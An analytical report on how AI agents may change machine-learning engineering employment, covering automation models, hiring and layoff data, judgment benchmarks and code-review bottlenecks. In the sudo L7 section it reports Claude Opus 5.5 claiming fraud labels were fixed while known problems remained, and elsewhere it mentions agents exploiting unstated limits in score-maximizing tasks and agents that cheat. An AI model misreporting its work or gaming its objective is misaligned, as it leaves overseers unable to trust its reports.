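In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb allow for AI's work on one task to change the value of the others. They use an O-ring model of production, named after the type of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. Machine-learning engineering is partly like this. An excellent new feature makes predictions worse if the live service computes it differently from the training code.

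*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Gans and Goldfarb's model, explains it step by step. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks and achieves a quality of *ah*/*n* on each, where *a* measures productivity. Output is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If the firm automates *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can spend all *h* hours on the rest, and output becomes

*θ*^*k* × [*ah*/(*n* − *k*)]^(*n* − *k*).

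Set the worker's original quality on each task to 1. Automation then raises output if

*θ* > [(*n* − *k*)/*n*]^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

If a job consists of ten tasks, automating one of them raises output as long as AI does it at least 39 percent as well as the worker did, because the worker can use the freed time to do the other nine better. The minimum rises to 50 percent for automating five of the tasks and 77 percent for nine. Automating all ten raises output only once AI fully matches the worker, because the worker has no tasks left to spend the freed time on.

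So the percentage of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. Engineers who do the last few tasks may become more valuable and better paid. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) reach a similar result in *The Remainder Effect* from the Acemoglu-Restrepo model, in which automation raises the returns to skill on the remaining tasks. Neither result alone implies that firms will keep as many engineers. In the essay's example, ten workers who each made one calculator a day can now make ten each, and if customers want no more calculators than before, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

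According to the essay, a firm also has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task when it is the last human task in a job than when 19 others remain, because only then does the firm save the salary. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that this would make displacement abrupt. Workers would become steadily more valuable until only one of their tasks was left to automate, and then lose their jobs.

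For machine-learning engineers, this argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm doesn't have to pay for each task separately. A general-purpose agent can do many of them from the start, and Meta's covers all six phases of an experiment. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds another reason for sudden gains. Automating a step is worth more when AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so the benefit arrives only after AI is good enough to handle a longer chain. This fits Meta's experience that an agent able to link the phases itself gains more than scripts do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) expects firms to hold back more from eliminating human tasks where tasks depend on one another, because doing so reduces output, and to hold back less where AI's work can replace people's.

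### Job advertisements and hires since 2022

US advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked on 28 February 2022, at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. They had fallen 39 percent by the time ChatGPT appeared nine months later. Pallás calculates that 53 percent of the total fall came before ChatGPT's release. Firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the US central bank's interest rate rose from 0.08 to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half, which made projects with distant payoffs less attractive. A tax change in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting developers' salaries immediately, until Congress reversed it in July 2025. Anyone who measures AI's effect from the 2022 peak will attribute to AI much of the decline that these other factors caused.

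Coding agents arrived during the recovery in software job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that US software advertisements had risen almost 15 percent since the launch of Claude Code in February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7 percent. Software advertisements were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37 percent, with some jobs in both groups. The 37 percent figure is the closest to a measure of demand for machine-learning engineers, but jobs with AI in the title can also be for developers who only use AI tools.

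The recovery in engineering openings has nearly stopped at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 of these companies, shows that engineering openings grew 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. Indeed's figures cover employers of every kind, so both sources may be right if much of the new demand comes from outside the technology industry, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

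US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44 percent while hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky takes the gap to mean that good engineers are getting harder to recruit. Firms may also be advertising jobs they don't intend to fill. Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company cited by Pallás, estimated that 18 to 22 percent of advertisements on its platform were for such jobs.

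By contrast, Pave, a company that collects pay data, found that a constant set of its client firms hired 9.0 percent more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024, according to an article that the Star-Telegram republished. A constant set leaves out firms that closed or left the database, which could make hiring look stronger than it was. But it also removes changes caused by new firms joining, so neither a constant nor a changing set is clearly better.

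Employment has changed much less than hiring. By Pallás's reading of official figures, employment in computer systems design and related services fell 5 percent, from a peak of 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. Advertisements for software jobs fell by about 70 percent from their peak, so a headcount forecast based on them would have greatly overstated the decline.

Teams are shifting towards more experienced people. Another copy of Pave's article, thedam.fm's *Artificial intelligence isn’t replacing the software engineer yet*, reports that engineers in the top two individual grades grew from 9.1 to 11.6 percent of all software engineers, and that the average age in AI and machine-learning engineering is rising. Firms may also be shifting some work to other occupations. Product managers, who decide what a product should do, rose from 16 percent of hires across five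 core product roles in 2021 to 21 percent in Rachitsky's latest data. If AI lets them build things that engineers used to build, extra demand for software could raise employment without raising the number of engineers.

### Payroll records and young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data from ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In data to July 2025, the gap was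 15 percent.

Experienced workers show no gap comparable to the one among young workers, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew about 4 percent. The gap among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, with little sign that more are leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. One would expect this pattern if AI were taking over work whose rules are written down, while experienced staff kept the work they had learned by doing.

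Rising interest rates are the best-known rival explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue that rates affected overall employment but do not explain this fall. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, lists other doubts. The gap shrinks after allowing for how much education each occupation requires. Some exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. The effect is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's total hiring now depend more on how the calculation is set up. The researchers therefore call the results descriptive and do not claim to have measured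 what AI caused. The study is also only indirect evidence about machine-learning engineers, because its occupation codes date from 2010 and do not list them. About 30 percent of the records lack a job title, which the researchers fill in where they can from the same worker's other records.

Crane and Soto look at workers of all ages in a national household survey. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, then calculate how coder employment would have grown if coders' share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant. This separates a slump in the industries that employ coders from a change in those industries' demand for coders. Coder employment was still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than before ChatGPT. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the estimate does not capture self-employment, so some of the slowdown may reflect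 coders starting their own businesses.

In the basic model, this slowdown gives a rough estimate of the elasticity of demand, *e*. After three years, coder employment is about 9 percent lower than it would have been without the slowdown. If AI caused all of that and raised coders' output by a factor of 1.2, roughly what METR's second trial found for returning developers, *e* would be 0.5. If AI instead doubled their output, *e* would be 0.87. Both values are below 1, so on this evidence demand has not grown fast enough to offset the gain in output. But if something else caused part of the slowdown, *e* is closer to 1 or above it. These are also short-run figures for coders across the economy, and demand for machine-learning engineers could well be stronger.

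### The dispute over AI-attributed layoffs

Employers increasingly give AI as the reason for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21 percent of the total and 160 percent more than a year earlier, according to the firm's figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent from a year earlier, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Technology companies announced 178,450 of those cuts, 16 percent more than the year before.

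The monthly figures vary widely. Companies attributed 20,992 announced job cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Most of the companies that cited AI in November were outside the technology industry. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprints remarks in which Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, mentioned consumer-goods makers and insurers. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Such plans provide little evidence about machine-learning engineering jobs, and many of the cuts will happen years after the announcement.

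Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies often credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, pointed to better AI models. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. One of its data scientists, who turned down Block's offer of a 75 percent pay rise to stay, reported very limited productivity gains from AI. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings, and gave AI as the main reason. About 150 of those jobs were in its augmented-reality division and covered a variety of roles, whereas cuts driven by AI should have fallen on programmers across the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it.

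Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a mass-layoff notice to tick a box if AI is a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by then, or 0.2 percent. In a survey of US hiring managers, 59 percent said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

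The largest technology firms' announcements are also hard to interpret. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but after the October cuts he told investors that the reason was the company's culture and not, for now, AI. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in May and July 2025 while spending heavily on data centres. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its own AI division in October 2025, and Google relied on smaller cuts and voluntary departures that year. None of these totals shows how many machine-learning engineers lost their jobs, or whether the firm hired others to replace them.

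Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that AI had not taken over the work of the people who were laid off, but a weaker case that AI did not cause the layoffs. In a survey they cite of more than 1,000 executives, only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39 percent had made smaller ones. AI is still the cause when a firm cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work, even if that expectation proves wrong and the firm has to rehire.

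The New York filings are weaker evidence than they appear, because employers fill in the form themselves. A company that exaggerates the role of AI to please investors could also understate it in a legal notice, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the filings may be inaccurate. CFi.CN also mentions research that finds layoffs relatively more common at large firms after they adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay dates from June 2026, before the latest rise in AI-attributed cuts, although that rise may only mean that more companies have learned the explanation is well received.

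One kind of AI-driven layoff applies directly to large technology firms. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, move jobs from older products to the fastest-growing ones, so total headcount could fall while the number of machine-learning engineers rises. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the data firm Lightcast say a company's plan must name the work that AI changes. That is a sensible test, and a layoff memo that gives the percentage of code written by AI, as Snap's did, fails it.

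### Shrinking without layoffs

A firm can reduce its headcount without layoffs by not replacing some of the people who leave each year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's effect to come through slower hiring, partly because layoffs mean severance pay, poor morale and the loss of people who understand the systems.

If a fraction *a* of engineers leaves each year and the firm replaces a fraction *r* of them, the share of the original headcount left after *t* years is

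[1 − *a*(1 − *r*)]^*t*.

If 10 percent of engineers leave each year and the firm replaces none, headcount falls 34 percent from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^4) and 61 percent by the end of 2035 (1 − 0.9^9). It halves around the middle of 2033. If the firm replaces half the engineers who leave, headcount falls 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 37 percent by the end of 2035.

In the basic model, an *A* of 2.8 and an elasticity of 0.5 reduce the number of engineers needed to 60 percent of the starting level. A hiring freeze with 10 percent annual attrition would achieve this in just under five years, and the reduction would not appear in layoff notices or Challenger's count. To halve headcount by the end of 2030 through departures alone, a firm would need nearly 16 percent of its engineers to leave each year.

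The 10 percent attrition rate would probably not stay constant. Engineers mostly leave for other jobs, so fewer would leave if large firms stopped hiring at the same time. At 5 percent annual attrition, a complete freeze would reduce headcount by 37 percent in nine years. A freeze also stops firms from hiring new graduates, so the average engineer gets older and more senior even if AI has no effect on senior work. This alone could explain the rise in senior engineers from 9.1 to 11.6 percent of the total in Pave's data. If the number of senior engineers had stayed the same, a 22 percent fall in the total would have produced that rise.

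## The work left to human engineers

A hiring freeze leaves a firm with fewer and more senior engineers. The number it will still need depends on which parts of the job AI cannot take over. A common prediction is that engineers will work "at a higher level of abstraction", specifying what a system should achieve while agents write the code. In machine-learning engineering, this means making a fairly specific set of decisions.

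### One request, before and after the code

Before a team at an advertising business can improve a ranking model, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Suppose the current model brings 10,000 clicks and 500 purchases for every million ads shown, and a new version would bring 10,300 clicks and 480 purchases. If a click is worth 50 cents to the firm, the 300 extra clicks add $150, so the new version is better only if each of the 20 lost purchases is worth less than $7.50. A program can do this calculation, but the value of a purchase depends on what advertisers will tolerate and how far ahead the firm is planning.

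The team also has to decide whether this is the right model to work on, since the same effort might gain more on another model or on better data. Then it has to set limits on the new version, which may have to answer within a fixed time, avoid data about people's health, and leave small advertisers with most of their current traffic. An agent maximizing a score can exploit anything the instructions fail to rule out, so leaving out a limit can do more damage than a bug. Someone also has to design the evaluation, including how long a live trial must run and which groups of users to examine separately.

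Engineers have more decisions to make after an agent has written and tested the change. In the test, purchases might rise 0.4 percent overall but fall 3 percent in one country. An engineer has to judge whether the fall is noise, then decide where to launch and what would justify undoing the launch. If the new version later overcharges advertisers, somebody has to explain the error to them and to the firm's executives, and fix whatever allowed it to happen. An engineer who directs agents on several models makes all these decisions for each model and divides the computing budget among the models.

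### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development and much other knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the execution step, but that better models alone will not be enough to automate deciding and delivering. They also say that experienced staff have the knowledge that makes AI useful to a firm, which they learned on the job and seldom write down. They cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, as saying that chief executives tend to overrate AI because they see a quick prototype and don't see the 90 percent of the work that a finished product still needs.

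Much of that 90 percent is routine, at least in machine-learning engineering. Model-serving code, monitoring and release checks come after the prototype, and Tran and colleagues could test agents on all of them automatically. Codex completed almost a third of their tasks. The part of delivery that is hard to automate is therefore much smaller than all the work after the prototype.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also hard to test as a whole. AI may decide badly because it lacks skill, and researchers can measure whether newer models do better. Or deciding may require more than skill, such as knowing aims that a firm's executives have never put into words, or having the authority to commit the firm's money, which a model would not gain even from a perfect score on a test of judgment.

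### Vague requests and hidden hazards

The most detailed measurement of this kind of skill in software is *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. *sudo L7* tests whether agents can work like staff engineers, the L7 of the title. Engineers at staff level or above wrote the 60 tasks, of which 38 use private production code from three companies and 22 use open-source projects. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?", and ten contain a false premise that the agent should refute. In some tasks the right response is a review or a warning, with no code.

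A fixed set of tests would reject many valid answers to such requests, so each task has a rubric, a hidden list of statements about what a good response does. The rubrics contain 1,287 statements in all, with a median of 22 per task. Most statements have a severity rating, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies every statement in the two highest severity classes. Of the 374 statements in these classes, 54 percent concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work or reported it truthfully. Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, grades each attempt. It reads the agent's log, runs its code and gives evidence for each verdict. Every model gets three attempts per task, with five hours per attempt and nobody to answer questions.

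Heiner and colleagues report results for 19 models as of 13 November 2026, including these ten:

| Model | Developer | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 31.1% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 18.9% |
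| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 16.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 12.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu AI | 9.4% |

GLM 5.3 came last of the 19, and Kimi K3 tied for 16th. Du and colleagues had found that, on the easiest Kaggle contests, both matched the best models they tested. The comparison is rough because the harnesses and rival models differ, but a model's skill at raising a score seems to be a poor guide to whether it notices what a request leaves out.

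Two of the tasks show what the engineers were looking for. In one, a user wants a typo fixed in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could replace the load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across machines, and a good engineer would warn the user first. In the other, a user of a charitable-giving app asks for a way to split donations between organizations. Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 tests passed, but the app already had this feature and Opus had come across the code for it.

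In the third task, which is the closest to machine-learning engineering, the agent has to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report by stating that the labels were fixed when known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, added checks that would expose the other problems, and explained what it could not repair without the actual data. An engineer who read only the first line of Opus's report could have trained a fraud model on bad labels.

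### How far to trust the 52 percent

Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 percent of attempts, compared with 32.2 percent for Fable 5.1. The 20-point difference exceeds the larger of Heiner and colleagues' margins of error, 17.3 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. However, the strict pass rule makes a modest improvement look large. Tasks have an average of 6.2 decisive statements each, and if an agent satisfied each statement independently with the same probability, these pass rates would mean that Fable 5.1 missed about 17 percent of the statements and Fable 5.2 about 10 percent. Misses probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make both miss rates higher.

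Heiner and colleagues report no attempts by people, so a staff engineer's score is unknown, though it would probably be well below 100 percent. In a check on five tasks, two engineers agreed on 85 percent of verdicts about individual statements, and three AI graders agreed with the first engineer about as often. If a grader wrongly failed 15 percent of decisive statements at random, a flawless attempt would pass 36 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 passed more often than that, so wrongful failures must be rarer or more clustered, but some good work presumably still fails. An engineer at a firm could also ask a colleague what the request meant.

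Every task came from a case where a leading model had failed, so the score understates how often agents handle ordinary requests. This selection could also inflate the gain between versions. If the engineers found these failures while using Fable 5.1 or related models, the tasks would be unusually hard for that model, and a successor with different weaknesses would score higher partly for that reason.

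The tasks are also general software engineering. Ruby and TypeScript are the most common languages, most of the work is on web applications, and few tasks resemble running experiments on a model. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that agents lack something expert-written data could teach them. The results may still be right, but a buyer of training data would want someone else to replicate them.

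Agents may be getting better at asking when a request is unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model fills routine gaps from context, asks focused questions and waits for the user before consequential decisions. This is the developer's own description, and the same model passed under a third of attempts on sudo L7, where it could not get answers to its questions. Its successor may be no better at this. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

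### Designing evaluations and judging proposals

For their November 2026 update on AI capabilities, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the researchers' verdict on the designs, although a design can be competent without being useful to METR. METR needs evaluations of the most capable AI systems, and a release test for one ad-ranking model is presumably easier to design.

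Choosing which proposals are worth an engineer's time is another task that requires judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher preferred one by at least two points and with strong confidence. The paper estimates that other researchers' scores pick the same winner 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

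With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A consistent error like this should be easier to correct than a general inability to judge quality, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

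Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. People are not very consistent judges either. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at only 53 percent before the discussions and the filtering, so the 77 percent applies to the clearest cases.

In two other comparisons, AI judges matched human judgments less closely than people did. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), an AI judge's ranking of research proposals has a correlation of 0.42 with a human panel's, against 0.58 for the human baseline. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best AI judges have correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' scores, and the experts have a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The average is easier to match than one expert's scores because it is less noisy. If the experts' scores are equally spread out,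 the AI judges' correlation with a single expert would be about 0.45 to 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 between the experts.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

AI is far better at choosing experiments once somebody has defined the problem and how to score it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, implements the experiments. The eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. *TasteVal* compares each model with the best expert attempt on the task and measures how much processor time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

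The best experts needed 2.3 times as much processor time as Opus 5.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and their runs cost about 30 times as much. For leading models, the processor-time ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. Even so, deciding which ideas deserve computing time is the second of the six phases of an experiment at Meta, and was one of the harder ones to call routine.

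Two studies suggest that models still struggle to find worthwhile problems. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models a snapshot of the research literature from 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to be the least likely to succeed, which suggests that the mismatch wasn't simply a sign of originality. Neither newer models nor more context closed the gap. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

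These tests cover research, but an engineer at an advertising firm seldom needs to come up with a new question. Most ideas for improving a ranking model come from a backlog, a recent paper or a drop in some metric. The gap between AI and humans in choosing problems is therefore likely to be narrower in engineering than in research, except in choosing the metric itself.

### A lasting role or a gap that closes

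One reading of these results is that people will keep making the decisions and answering for failures indefinitely. Firms' current practice is consistent with this. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no sign that the companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend money. The same study found that agents judged their own proposals less well. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that even if AI takes over every task with a metric to improve, people will still have to decide which metrics are worth improving and why.

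Slow feedback is the best reason to expect the gap to last. A training program can reward a faster kernel within seconds. It may take years to learn that an aggressive ranking metric drove users away, and by then hundreds of other changes will have affected the same users. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it measured in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

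The other reading is that judgment tasks will be automated a few years after routine ones. Fable's 20-point gain on sudo L7 and METR's higher ratings for evaluation design both fit this. Developers can also train judgment without an automatic check. Surge AI has used expert rubrics as training rewards, and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes using signals from the research community to train models to judge ideas and propose ones with more impact. A large technology firm has years of launch proposals, with reviewers' decisions and measured results, which are better suited to its own work.

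The second reading seems more likely for judgments that experienced engineers can recognize as right or wrong soon afterwards, such as spotting a hazardous deployment, questioning a false premise, choosing the next experiment and writing an honest report. Agents already succeed at some of these about half the time on tasks chosen to make them fail, and the forecast period is still three years away. It would be surprising if most of that gap remained in 2035. But the near-chance scores of leading models on TASTE suggest that some kinds of judgment do not improve with general ability.

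Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about aims and responsibility. Someone has to decide how much a purchase is worth compared with a click, and a more capable model cannot discover the answer if the executives disagree. But firms can hand over authority gradually, for example by letting an agent launch any change within fixed limits. A person would then set the limits once instead of approving each launch. So people may keep the final say throughout the period but spend very little time using it.

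### How many people the remaining work needs

Work that only people can do doesn't necessarily employ many people. Suppose a firm has 100 ranking models and 200 engineers, or two engineers per model, the same ratio as at Meta before it introduced its agent. Each model yields ten launch proposals a year. For each proposal, people spend a total of 20 hours choosing the problem, specifying the limits, weighing the results and deciding on the launch. That adds up to 20,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for 12.5 engineers at 1,600 hours each.

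If agents take over everything else and also produce five times as many proposals, the answer depends on how many of them people look at:

| Who handles the proposals | Proposals people decide on, per year | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything, as before | 1,000 | 200 |
| Agents execute, people decide on every proposal | 5,000 | 63 |
| Agents execute, people decide on as many as before | 1,000 | 12.5 |
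| Agents execute and screen, people decide on the best tenth | 500 | 6 |

The hours are invented, but Meta's reported ratio for early adopters, three engineers for eight models, would give about 38 engineers, which is within this range. In every row except the first, headcount for these models falls by more than half, even though people make all the important decisions. The table leaves out the work of reviewing the agents' code and any extra work that cheaper engineering would make worthwhile. If the firm improved 500 models in the same way, it would need 313 engineers if they decided on every proposal, but only 31 if agents did the screening.

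A firm also needs some engineers whose hours of work would not alone justify employing them. Someone who understands a model that earns millions of dollars a day has to be on call in case it fails at night, and one person cannot do this every night of the year. The team therefore has a minimum size, though a small one.

### Training the next senior engineers

Senior engineers now make most of the remaining decisions, and they learned to make them partly by doing the routine work. An engineer who has cleaned hundreds of datasets can recognize a suspicious one. If firms hire fewer graduates because agents clean the data, as payroll records for young workers suggest may be happening, they will eventually have fewer engineers with that experience.

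The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 1,000 senior engineers, 10 percent of them leave each year, and graduates need six years to reach that level. To stay at 1,000, the firm has to promote 100 people a year. If it cuts graduate hiring by three-quarters at the start of 2027, promotions continue at the old rate until the end of 2032, because earlier graduates are still moving up. After that the firm promotes only 25 a year, and the number of senior engineers falls to about 800 by the end of 2035 and 570 by the end of 2040.

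Whether this matters depends on the forecast in the previous table. The firm will have more than enough senior engineers if it needs only a third of them by 2035, but too few if demand for them has grown. Every competitor that made the same cut would also be short, so hiring from one another wouldn't help. A single firm has little reason to prevent such a shortage, since an engineer it trains for six years can leave for a rival. A firm that wrongly bets on AI replacing senior engineers by the mid-2030s also can't reverse the decision quickly.

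Agents might shorten junior engineers' training. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, the human experts wrote no code. They proposed an experiment, read the result and proposed another. A junior engineer working this way could see the outcomes of many more experiments in a year than one who spends several weeks on each round, and people learn from outcomes which ideas tend to work. Discussion may also help. In Baig and colleagues' study, talking through disagreements and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement among researchers from 53 to 68 percent, although people who agree more are not necessarily right more often.

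Beginners may approve an agent's work without being able to tell whether it is right. A firm could guard against this by having juniors predict each result before they see it, or do some tasks by hand that an agent would finish sooner. Both take time that a team under pressure will want to save. There is little direct evidence yet on how well engineers who learned the job by supervising agents judge a difficult launch, because the first graduates to learn this way started work only a year or two ago.

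## What would slow automation at large firms

Even an engineer who can judge an agent's work needs time to read it. At most software companies, a second engineer reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code, a step called code review. AI has sped up writing code far more than reading it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, reports that the bottleneck there has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

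Review of agents' work is the best measured of the factors that could slow automation. Firms also have to deal with agents that cheat, the cost of running agents, limits on what agents may access or change, old systems and legal requirements. Any of these could delay automation even if AI capability kept growing at its recent rate and models no longer had weak judgment.

### More code than people can read

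*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year, while the changes that people merged grew 105.9 percent longer. Together, these increases mean roughly 3.1 times as much code per developer to review. AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

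Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding agents increased code more than finished work at hundreds of companies that use Jellyfish, a program for tracking engineering teams' activity. They compared firms that adopted agents at different times. In the August version of the paper, agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, but the rise in finished tasks was no larger than 12 percent and too small to distinguish from zero. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the November version, which uses newer data. Pull requests, the changes engineers submit for review, rose 35.7 percent, while finished tasks rose 13.7 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance. Approval took 56.1 percent longer. Firms shifted labour from coding, which fell by 22.7 percent, to review, which rose by 43.4 percent. They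 can't easily fix the delay by hiring, because in 82.8 percent of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

A simple model shows how review caps the gain from AI. Suppose review took a share *r* of engineers' working time before AI, people still have to review everything, and AI makes all the other work *g* times as fast. Output per engineer then rises by a factor of

*U* = 1 / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*g*],

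which can never exceed 1/*r*. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Eight hours out of 40 makes *r* 20 percent, which limits the gain to a factor of five.

| Share of old working time spent on review | Other work 2 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast | No limit on speed |
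|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Twenty percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of time engineers spent on code review before AI. Newman and colleagues measured it after AI had increased the amount of code to review, and they surveyed only people who had recently commented on code. But in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, active review takes 58.5 percent longer for AI-era changes, which would raise a 20 percent share to about 32 percent and lower the cap on speedup to 3.2 times.

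Capping the increase in output per engineer at three or five times does little to protect jobs, because a firm that wants no extra work can halve its headcount once output per engineer doubles. The cap doesn't prevent task automation either, since a task is still automated if an agent does it and a person only approves the result. The cap mainly affects the second outcome, in which the job becomes supervision. If review takes 20 percent of an engineer's week and only the other work becomes five times as fast, review grows to 56 percent of the week.

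### Reading less

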